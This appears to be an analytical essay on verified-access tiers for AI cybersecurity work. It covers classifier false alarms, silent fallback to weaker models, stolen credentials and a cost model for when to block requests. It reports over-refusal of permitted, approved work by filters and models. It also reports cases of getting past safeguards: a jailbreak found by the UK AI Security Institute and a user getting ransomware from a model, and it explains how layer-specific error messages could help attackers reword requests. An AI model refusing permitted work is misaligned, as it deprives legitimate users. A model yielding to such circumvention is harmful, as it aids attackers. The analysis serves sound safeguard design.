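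OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) has more precise numbers for the filters on a coding model that the company released in February. A fast classifier picked out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decided whether it was dangerous. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on examples that its security experts had labeled:

| | Dangerous examples it caught (recall) | Flags that were correct (precision) |
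|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

Nearly two in three flagged prompts and three in four flagged responses were therefore false alarms. OpenAI writes that it put safety first by catching as much as possible, so its safeguards would sometimes block low-risk work.

But these figures don't mean that the filter blocked most legitimate work, because OpenAI chose hard examples, including requests on the border between high and low risk. Precision also depends on how rare dangerous requests are. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches it but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless requests, then about ten of every eleven flags are false alarms, even though 99.9% of harmless requests get through.

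The test is also a poor measure of errors for verified users. The filter was meant to detect high-risk dual-use work as well as harmful actions, so a flag on the tester's exploit would count as correct even though her tier permits exploits. Campbell and colleagues' refusal rates don't measure how often verified users are refused either, because the students in that study had no approval that the models could check.

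OpenAI's later tests of its access tiers come closer to measuring how often verified users are blocked. GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue failed to complete 10% of the requests for proof-of-concept exploits. If all of those failures were refusals of work that Blue is supposed to allow, then 10% is a block rate for approved users. But OpenAI selected the prompts, and presumably had every setting correct. The rate for customers could be lower if their requests are easier, or higher if some of their settings are wrong.

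### What users report

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, security practitioner Graham Helton describes having trouble before approval and very little afterward. In April, Helton asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to look for interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, small programs that run automatically during actions such as saving a change. Claude Code returned an error message citing "violative cyber content", with a link to the verification form and a suggestion to switch to an older model if the refusals continued.

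Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use work a few days later but still prohibited ransomware. In this one case, the safeguards had blocked something fairly innocent before the approval, yet they didn't stop Helton from later getting the model to write ransomware.

Complaints on OpenAI's forum mostly come from people who couldn't get approved at all. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, an approved user lost access on July 7 because their paid subscription had lapsed. They resubscribed and submitted the same identity documents, but the site kept asking them to try again. Support staff said they couldn't explain or override the result. Others described the same message, and several had moved to Claude. One, who was auditing their own code, had become afraid to ask ChatGPT anything about security in case OpenAI closed their account.

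*"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* describes a researcher who passed the identity check but whose application still failed. OpenAI's representative replied that the program didn't allow retries, although the instructions on the site were to retry. The researcher said a teammate succeeded after a few attempts on different devices.

None of these users had a valid approval when the system rejected them, so these cases are not dropped authorizations. OpenAI may have had good reasons for some of the rejections. They still matter as a separate drawback of verified access, because people who can't get approved don't benefit from well-designed layers after that step.

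Public reports of blocks after approval are much rarer. This could mean that approval usually works, or that approved users take their problems to an account manager instead of a forum. People also have little reason to post when a request succeeds, so complaints can't be used to calculate how often approved users are blocked. The most detailed public record of approved users losing access comes from OpenAI's handling of Codex in February.

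### Codex and the weaker model

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5. It announced in the system card that it would send some high-risk requests to a less capable model, and it warned in the launch post for Trusted Access that security professionals might be affected while it adjusted its classifiers. The policy was therefore public from the first day, but users received no notice when it applied to them.

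A week later, a paying Codex user noticed that the model had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering, according to *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News. A later commenter reported that the problem had come back even though they had verified with OpenAI. If that is accurate, it was both a dropped authorization and a silent fallback, but the only evidence is one anonymous sentence without a log.

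OpenAI had by then said that it planned to add notices, in a statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. Codex's code is public, so its repository shows the notices arriving. On February 16, Matin (2026), in *add(core): safety check downgrade warning*, made Codex compare the model the user had requested with the model the server reported using. If they differed, Codex would show one warning per turn, with directions to the verification page. A follow-up change, *Feat: add model reroute notification*, put the same facts in a form that other programs could read:

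```
from_model:  the model the user requested
to_model:    the model that answered
reason:      high_risk_cyber_activity
```

Release notes from February 18, reproduced in GitClear's *Codex* (2026), mention "reduced false-positive safety-check downgrade behavior". The repository's *Commit graph* (2026) shows that this fix corrected false warnings about rerouting, not the rerouting itself. Codex had been reading the model's name from a part of the response that could be misleading, so it sometimes warned users about a switch that hadn't happened. The fix doesn't show how often actual switches were justified.

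Rerouting continued after that. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* reports that by late April, repeated flags could cause OpenAI to reroute every request from an account. It also collects complaints from programmers doing ordinary work, including one who had been rearranging a user interface.

Starting with GPT-5.6, Codex holds the answer while a further check runs, and the user can wait or choose a faster, weaker model. OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". This is a better design because the user decides whether to accept a weaker answer. But the promise covers only this control. OpenAI's Daybreak guide still lists a switch to a fallback model as a possible outcome for approved customers, though they now get a message.

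### From one request to twenty

Even a small failure rate matters when an AI agent makes many requests in a row. Suppose that each of five layers honors a valid approval 99% of the time, and that failures are independent. A single request then succeeds about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). A task with 20 such requests must pass 100 checks, so it finishes without a block about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

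| Each layer honors the approval | One request succeeds | All 20 requests succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99% |

For a 95% chance of finishing the task, each layer must be about 99.95% reliable. Reliability that seems excellent in a chat, where the tester can ask again, is therefore poor for an agent working overnight.

The independence assumption makes the result look worse than it probably is. If the tester's program has the wrong key, all 20 requests would fail, so wrong settings affect a 20-step task no more often than a single request. Some steps also don't need the tier. If only four of the 20 involve exploits, the task succeeds 82% of the time when each layer is 99% reliable.

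The agent could also retry each blocked request once, which would raise the success rate from 37% to 95% if the second attempt had the same independent chance of success as the first. However, OpenAI's account-level checks respond to a high volume of requests that look risky, and further requests of this kind prolong the checks. An agent that keeps resubmitting an exploit that was blocked because its authorization was dropped may therefore trigger or prolong checks on the whole account.

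This arithmetic doesn't count silent fallbacks. If a weaker model takes over at the sixth step, the remaining steps build on its output. The task still counts as finished, and the tester has no reason to check it more carefully than usual.

### During an incident

How much harm a block does depends mostly on how long the user can wait. If the tester is validating a patch, she can lose an afternoon and finish the next day. But if her colleague finds an intruder on the company's network and asks the model to analyze the malware, every hour of delay gives the intruder more time to act.

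One reason OpenAI gave for starting the program was that capable models can help defenders respond faster. Attackers may be getting faster too. After a break-in at the cloud company Vercel in April, its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, wrote that the attackers had "moved with surprising velocity" and that he strongly suspected AI had helped them. Helton quotes this remark, which is a victim's impression rather than a measurement.

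The companies' own waiting times are long by comparison:

| Problem | Time before access returns or begins |
|---|---|
| An administrator corrects an OpenAI project setting | Up to about 15 minutes |
| An individual Daybreak user loses every way to sign in except a recovery key | At least 48 hours |
| The team hasn't applied for Anthropic's Defense Access | Two days (target) |
| OpenAI limits API access over suspicious activity | Up to 7 days, unless an appeal succeeds |
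| The team hasn't applied for Anthropic's Red Team Access | Two weeks (target); longer in October because of demand |

An incident also makes blocks more likely. The responder pastes in malware and the intruder's commands, so her requests resemble an attack. She sends many of them within a few hours, and a high volume of apparently risky requests triggers OpenAI's account-level checks. On GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, those checks can slow every request from the account, including ones unrelated to security. OpenAI says Trusted Access reduces unnecessary friction but that other safeguards continue to apply, so it's unclear whether approval exempts her from these checks.

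If the model refuses, she at least knows to examine the malware herself, call in a specialist or use another company's model. If the system switches her to a weaker model without telling her, that model may miss the program that lets the intruder back in, and she may reconnect the server as a result.

The extent of the harm from such failures is unknown. The users who complained on OpenAI's forum lost time and subscription fees, but none described a break-in that succeeded because a model refused to help. A refusal might delay a team by only minutes if it has a second approved provider, but could delay it by days if it had built its whole response around one model.

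### Errors that point to the fault

Better error messages would shorten most of these delays. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI's API can return the same code, `cyber_policy`, whether it has suspended their access or blocked just one request. The tester can't tell from the code whether she should appeal a suspension or perhaps revise her request.

The wording of the message can also depend on which layer intervened. In OpenAI's React demonstration, the system flagged a request and showed a message inviting the user to rephrase it or join Trusted Access, while the model offered a safer alternative when it refused. An approved tester could get either message because of an error, and neither would mention that she already had approval.

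A useful error would name the layer that stopped the request and the permission it failed to find. For the tester, the AI company might keep a record like this one, with invented fields:

```
request_id:        c41f-77a0
model_requested:   strong-model
model_used:        strong-model
tier_requested:    red-team
tier_found_by:
    account gate:        red-team
    input classifier:    red-team
    router:              red-team
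    output classifier:   none
blocked_by:        output classifier
```

Her settings are evidently fine, because three layers found her tier. The approval was lost before it reached the output classifier, so the AI company has to fix the problem, and she can stop rewriting her request.

Trained refusals need different treatment because the model writes them as ordinary text and its explanations for them are unreliable. If the record shows that every layer found her tier and nothing blocked the request, the refusal must have come from the model. The company could then switch her to a model trained to refuse less.

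Codex's `model/rerouted` notice already reports a change of model. If successful responses also stated the tier, a program could detect a lost approval before it caused a refusal. In unattended work, the program has to act on this information itself. The red team could set its nightly program to stop if the model or tier differs from what it requested, since a stopped task is much easier to deal with than a wrong report.

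### Testing the whole path

Clear errors help after something has failed, but to find problems before an incident, the team has to send a request through every layer and check the result. OpenAI recommends confirming access after setup with a direct request, because its list of available models may omit some Daybreak models. This check would be worth repeating every day and after any change to a key, a model or the list of administrators.

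The test should use a request that only the tier unlocks, such as an exploit for a practice program that the team wrote with a deliberate flaw. Three versions would cover the main faults:

| Key | Tier selected | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Red team's project | Yes | The model writes the exploit |
| Red team's project | No | Standard safeguards apply |
| Customer chatbot's project | Yes | Standard safeguards apply |

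The last two check for the opposite fault, where someone gets access they shouldn't have. A team that tested only whether its exploits worked would never notice that the chatbot could also write them.

A daily test quickly reveals a wrong key, but it is poor at finding a classifier that misfires occasionally. If a layer drops 5% of approvals, a single test misses the problem 19 times out of 20. It would take 59 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Customers shouldn't run this many themselves, because dozens of exploit requests might trip the account monitor. The AI company can run the tests from its own accounts, for every combination of tier, model and interface, before it releases a new classifier. It could then publish the failure rate, which is missing now.

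### What attackers could learn

Detailed error messages could also help attackers get around the safeguards. An attacker who knows that the input classifier blocked a request can keep rewording it until it passes, then move on to the next layer. For the same reason, OpenAI left details that might help attackers out of the public version of its safeguards report for GPT-5.3-Codex.

But attackers can already tell some layers apart, because a system flag, a model's refusal and an API error all look different. Skilled attackers may not need much more information than that. In about ten hours of manual testing, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex that worked across the prohibited requests OpenAI had supplied, though it needed many retries. The institute had special access to the model, so an outsider might take longer.

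The company can also choose who sees the details. An unverified user could get a general refusal with a link to the application form, as Helton did. A verified user could get a short code and a request number, and her administrator could log in and open the full record with that number. This would keep the details out of the nightly program's replies, where a stranger might read them. The record needs to show only whether each layer found the tier, not the classifier's score or the words that triggered it, which would be more useful to an attacker.

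A thief with the tester's login could also read the short codes, but would learn little from them about approved work, because the layers already allow that work. For prohibited requests such as ransomware, the code could indicate that no tier permits them without identifying the layer that stopped them. The tester doesn't need to know which layer it was, because she has no missing approval to restore.

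## Does a stolen credential cost more than a dropped authorization?

The more reliably a company carries the tester's approval through its safeguards, the more useful her credential is to a thief. The company could block suspicious requests from verified accounts more readily, but it would then block more of the tester's requests too. How readily it should block them depends on how often people misuse verified access and how much harm they do compared with a wrong block.

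### A market in stolen access

Criminals steal access to AI models in bulk, often just so that someone else pays for it. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that its security firm Mandiant investigated. In one, a reseller ran up almost $1 million in model costs at a victim company while charging its own customers about $60 a month for unlimited use, according to Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026). In another, the thieves made more than 500,000 calls to a model in less than eight hours. Several victims weren't using the AI services before the thieves turned them on.

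Some thieves find keys that programmers have accidentally published in their code. Others use malware to copy *session tokens*, the pieces of data a browser keeps so that people don't have to log in on every visit. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, examined a collection of stolen data that appeared on Telegram in August. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and included thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies, plus dozens of working API keys. The token count includes general sign-in tokens for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so many of the victims may never have used those companies' AI models.

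Attackers also use stolen AI access to run attacks at the owner's expense. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI keys in a series of break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and probed an identity company. Pogorelec's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that the security firm Bitsight found a hacking tool for sale that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. Its seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, a figure Bitsight couldn't verify.

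This is good evidence that theft is common, though it mostly concerns ordinary paid access. Anthropic's findings on restricted models look encouraging, but they don't rule out misuse of verified accounts. Among the hacking operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found none that used its Fable or Mythos models, and only vetted organizations could use Mythos. But attackers did use Opus and Sonnet, and the Cyber Verification Program applied to certain Opus and Sonnet models in those months. Anthropic could also count only the misuse it detected.

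### Shared access and mistaken approvals

The best-known leak of a restricted model involved an insider. In April, a few people in a private online chat got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Only about 40 companies were supposed to have access. One member of the group was an Anthropic contractor, and this helped them get in, according to Bloomberg reporting that Quiroz-Gutierrez summarizes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026). The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems.

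David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. Lindner was guessing at the number, but his reasoning is sound, because a company that vets an organization also relies on everyone the organization lets in, including its contractors.

Ordinary customers share and resell accounts as well. When OpenAI users reported a wave of account closures on November 8, many complaints came from people who had resold access or shared an account, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号*, 2026). Others said they had done neither. OpenAI hadn't made a statement, so nobody outside the company could tell how many closures were mistakes.

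Mistaken approvals are even harder to count. The clearest public case is the verification fault for which OpenAI apologized, and it is still ambiguous. OpenAI had acknowledged the fault on its help page by August 20. In a forum thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user described having access for more than a month and then losing it without an email or a warning. Support staff said a technical issue had affected a limited number of people and suggested reapplying. The new application failed, and support then called the result definitive and said it couldn't restore the earlier approval.

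OpenAI hasn't explained what went wrong. The fault may have let through people who didn't meet the requirements, in which case removing them corrected wrong approvals. Or it may have damaged the records of people who did meet them, in which case OpenAI dropped valid authorizations and made their holders start again. The first explanation fits somewhat better, because OpenAI removed access after correcting the fault and offered a new review under current rules. But a faulty check can also approve real defenders, so the cleanup probably cut off some people who deserved access.

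A check can also work properly and still approve a criminal, because a record of genuine security work is good evidence of skill but weaker evidence of honesty. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have earned legitimate bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted.

### What the countermeasures prevent

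OpenAI and Anthropic have made verified accounts harder to steal, mostly by adding conditions to the login. Each condition can also keep an approved user from logging in.

| Measure | What it prevents | Approved users it can lock out |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security key | Phishing and reuse of stolen passwords | Someone who loses the key or owns an unsupported one |
| API keys replaced within seven days | Long use of a leaked key | A team whose program still has the expired key |
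| Workload identity in place of API keys | Theft of keys from code and files | A small team without a suitable identity service |
| Address allowlist | Use of a stolen credential from another network | A responder working from home or a new server |
| Usage caps | Heavy use before anyone notices the theft | A team that needs far more than usual in an emergency |
| Revocation | Further use after the company notices | Anyone the company suspects by mistake |

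A hardware key signs a random number that the website sends at each login, using a private key that never leaves the device. The browser includes the site's address in what the device signs, so a fake site can't reuse the signature on the real one. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes the identity check, which connects a real person to the account, from the hardware key, which protects the account afterward. OpenAI first gave individual members until September 1 to comply, then extended the deadline to October 1.

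Some legitimate users can't easily meet the requirement. OpenAI doesn't accept two models of key made by TrustKey, and it doesn't offer the necessary security setting on employer-managed accounts. Support staff can't bypass the setting, so impostors can't get in through them, but an owner who loses every sign-in method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently.

A hardware key also protects only the login, and a thief with a copied session token doesn't have to log in. When malware stole Claude sessions this way, Anthropic signed the affected users out, revoked the stolen tokens and refunded unauthorized charges, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning*. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, points out in *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* that revoking a session leaves the malware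 on the computer, where it can steal the next one.

For programs, replacing keys every seven days would have cut the three weeks in Anthropic's case to one at most, if the thief couldn't also get the replacement. Weekly replacement does little to prevent the first attack, though. When the security firm Entro Labs deliberately published working Amazon keys, attackers began testing them after 17 minutes on average, according to GBHackers (2025). A key that is replaced every seven days and stolen at a random time would still work for three and a half days on average, about 300 times as long as those attackers took to start.

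This is a good reason to stop using such keys, as Anthropic will require for Defense Access from December 15. Workspaces with Red Team or Specialized Access in its developer console already have to turn them off. Anthropic recommends replacing them with *workload identity federation*, in which the platform running a program signs a short statement identifying that program. Anthropic checks the signature and returns an access token that soon expires, so developers have no long-lived key to leave in a file. An intruder who controls the running program could still get tokens, but only while they remained inside the system.

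Kirk notes that an address allowlist makes a copied credential useless outside the customer's network. This works much better for the red team's nightly program, which always runs in the same place, than for a consultant who moves between clients' offices. Usage caps are cruder, but one might have taken only minutes to stop the theft of 500,000 calls.

Mistaken revocations are easier to document than the other lockouts. On June 5, OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts and restored them the same day, according to a copy of its status notices in Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326*. The report by 机器之心 describes a worse case, in which OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (working out how software operates from the finished program). OpenAI reinstated the researcher 11 days later, apologized, and said it had never prohibited reverse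 engineering. During a break-in, losing the model for 11 days would be as bad as never having had access.

Most of the other lockouts are easier to cope with than a misfiring classifier because a team can prepare for them. The team can register a spare hardware key, list its backup network's addresses and check that both work before an emergency.

### When to block

These measures won't stop every theft, so classifiers still have to treat some requests from verified accounts with suspicion. A standard calculation shows how much suspicion is worthwhile.

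Let *p* be the share of requests in a tier that are misuse. Let *F* be the harm done by blocking a legitimate request, and *M* the harm done by serving a misuse request. The classifier gives each request a score. The *likelihood ratio*, *L*, is how common that score is among misuse requests divided by how common it is among legitimate ones. If 40% of misuse requests get a certain score and 0.4% of legitimate ones do, then *L* is 100. A ratio of 1 means the score provides no evidence either way.

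Among requests with the same score, misuse and legitimate work occur in the proportion *L·p* to *1 − p*. Serving all of them costs *M* for each harmful request, and blocking all of them costs *F* for each legitimate one:

```
cost of serving:     L · p · M
cost of blocking:    (1 − p) · F

block if    L · p · M  >  (1 − p) · F

that is,    L  >  (F / M) · (1 − p) / p
```

Suppose *M* is 1,000 times *F*. This ratio and the other numbers in the examples below are made up for illustration.

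| Misuse in the tier | Block if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 request in 1,000 | about 1 |
| 1 request in 100,000 | about 100 |
| 1 in 100,000, but thieves have also hijacked 1 session in 1,000 and half their requests are misuse | about 2 |

In the first row, the company should block anything that looks slightly more like misuse than legitimate work. If vetting reduces misuse to 1 in 100,000, the company can wait for a hundred times as much evidence before blocking. This is the mathematical case for verified tiers, and it holds even if the company cares just as much about the harm.

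In the third row, theft undoes most of that benefit, and the threshold falls almost all the way back, even though 999 sessions in 1,000 belong to approved users. The thieves' misuse amounts to 1 request in 2,000, fifty times as much as the approved users' own.

This would be a serious problem for the tester. If exploit requests make up half of the misuse in her tier and a fifth of the legitimate work, a request for an exploit has a likelihood ratio of 2.5. She would get her answer at a threshold of 100 but not at a threshold of 2. A company that followed the rule literally would block routine exploit requests in a tier it had created to allow them.

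The ratio also has to be calculated for the tester's own tier. If only one in 10,000 legitimate requests from the general public is for an exploit, the ratio for such a request is 5,000 in the public tier. A company that applied that figure to verified users would block the tester even at a threshold of 100, because it would be treating a normal part of her job as evidence against her.

### What the thief wants

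The third row assumes that half the thief's requests are harmful, which may be far too high. Much of the stolen access that Google and Kirk describe goes to people who want a cheaper model, and most of them presumably use it for ordinary tasks. If 1% of the requests from hijacked sessions were harmful, the threshold would be about 50 instead of 2.

But thieves can also send far more requests than the account's owner. If a hijacked session produced ten times as many requests as a normal one, and half were harmful, the threshold would fall to about 0.2. When the threshold is below 1, the company should block even requests whose scores give no evidence either way, and serve only those that look clearly more innocent than average. Capping each account's usage limits this effect without changing how the classifier scores requests.

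Better account security also raises the threshold. If hardware keys, allowlists and the other measures cut hijacking from 1 session in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the threshold would rise from 2 to about 67, even if half the thief's requests were harmful, and the tester would get her exploit again. She may therefore find a hardware key worth the inconvenience, since it lets the company relax a classifier that would otherwise stop her every day.

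The company also need not apply the same threshold to every session. Kirk recommends watching sessions for changes that suggest reuse of a stolen token. If a monitor could identify 90% of hijacked sessions and set them aside, the threshold for the rest would be about 17. Instead of blocking the sessions it sets aside, the company can ask the user to touch her hardware key. This takes the tester only a few seconds, and a thief with only a copied session can't do it.

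Requiring a touch wouldn't stop a criminal the company had wrongly approved, or a tester who lends a colleague both her account and her key. It also doesn't suit the nightly program, which would have to wait until someone arrived in the morning. For interactive work, though, the company could reasonably ask for a touch at a much lower level of suspicion than it would need to refuse a request.

### Higher tiers and urgent work

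The 1,000-to-1 ratio between the two harms should vary with the work. Helping someone attack a power grid could do far more damage than helping them attack one company's web server, and wrongly blocking an authorized user does more harm during a break-in than when no attack is under way.

| Situation | *M* as a multiple of *F* | Misuse | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical-infrastructure testing | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 |
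| The same, with stricter vetting | 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 10 |
| Urgent defense | 20 | 1 in 2,000 | about 100 |
| Urgent defense, with more stolen accounts | 20 | 1 in 200 | about 10 |

In the first two rows, the company can be permissive only if misuse is extremely rare. This supports Anthropic's practice of requiring stronger safeguards at each access level. Red Team Access requires background checks, devices that the organization controls and limits on outbound network traffic. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices. Similarly, OpenAI rates the hacking risk of GPT-5.6-Cyber as "High" and that of GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical", and it requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber even from organizations that have Daybreak Red.

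In the third row, a wrong block does 50 times as much harm as before, which brings the threshold back to 100 despite the hijacked sessions. A team responding to an intruder should therefore get more benefit of the doubt. But an intruder on the network may also have stolen the team's credentials. If the emergency makes misuse ten times as common, as in the last row, the team loses most of that extra benefit of the doubt.

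The company also needs more reliable evidence of urgency than the request itself, because a thief can type "this is an emergency" as easily as the responder can. The customer's administrator could declare an incident with a hardware key, from a device outside the affected network. The company could then raise the threshold for a day for named responders doing defensive work, and leave the threshold for exploit development unchanged.

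### How much harm a theft adds

*M* should measure the added harm from serving a request, which is less than the total harm the thief goes on to do. If the thief could have gotten the same exploit elsewhere, serving the request only saved them some time.

Some evidence suggests that attackers have alternatives. Bitsight tracked posts on 16 criminal forums between February and August, and mentions of *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, rose sharply. Pogorelec reports that skilled attackers are moving toward these models because no provider can check their requests or close their accounts. Forum mentions are an imperfect measure of use, but attackers have a clear reason to switch. If they could use open models to do nine-tenths of the damage that a stolen tier makes possible, the theft would add a tenth as much harm, and the threshold in the hijacking example would rise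 from 2 to 20.

Attackers can also use ordinary access to commercial models instead of stealing verified access. The criminals in Anthropic's report ran large campaigns on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic considers this use of AI throughout an attack a more pronounced risk than exploit writing alone. Verified access would have made parts of the work easier, but a company would overstate the harm from a stolen credential if it counted the whole campaign.

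Criminals still steal keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google even though they could use open models cheaply. One reseller advertised an open model at about five cents per million input tokens, so cost doesn't fully explain the thefts. The closed models are presumably better at something these buyers want. That advantage should be greatest just after a new closed model appears and shrink as open models catch up, which would justify tighter thresholds at launch and looser ones later.

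A harder objection is that the average harm may depend almost entirely on an event that hasn't happened yet. Suppose serving a harmful request usually does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong block, but one in a million does 10 billion times as much, perhaps because the exploit spreads through hospitals in several countries. The rare case adds 10,000 to the average, ten times as much as all the others combined. The threshold in the hijacking example then drops from 2 to about 0.2. A company could serve hundreds of thousands of harmful requests, see only modest damage and still badly underestimate *M*.

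This objection is right about the statistics, but it also applies to wrongly blocked requests. Most delay the tester by an hour, but one might stop her from discovering that a patch for widely used hospital software doesn't work, and attackers might find out first. Nobody knows which of these rare disasters is more likely, so the possibility of catastrophe doesn't by itself justify stricter classifiers for everyone.

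The risk of catastrophe does justify separating the work that could plausibly lead to one. A single value of *M* for all of cybersecurity would be too low for attacks on power grids and too high for a test of a patched web server. With a value for each category, the company can put the most dangerous work in a small tier or prohibit it, without letting the risk of catastrophe determine how it treats ordinary exploits.

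### Thefts and wrong blocks in total

One stolen credential usually does more harm than one dropped authorization, because a thief can send many requests before anyone notices. If a thief gets 50 harmful answers, each 1,000 times as harmful as a wrong block, the theft does as much harm as 50,000 wrong blocks.

But wrong blocks may be far more frequent. If a workspace sends 500 requests a month that need its tier, and 5% are wrongly blocked, it has 300 wrong blocks a year. 167 such workspaces would have about 50,000. The two kinds of error would then do equal harm if thieves used one workspace in 167 this way each year. If open models reduced the added harm to a tenth, the break-even rate would be one in 17.

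Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports how many verified accounts thieves have taken over, so we can't tell which side of that line they are on. To be 95% confident that misuse in a tier is below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would need to examine about 300,000 randomly chosen requests and find no misuse. Counting confirmed account thefts would be much easier, since the companies already investigate them. Dividing that count by the number of verified accounts would give a minimum rate of theft.
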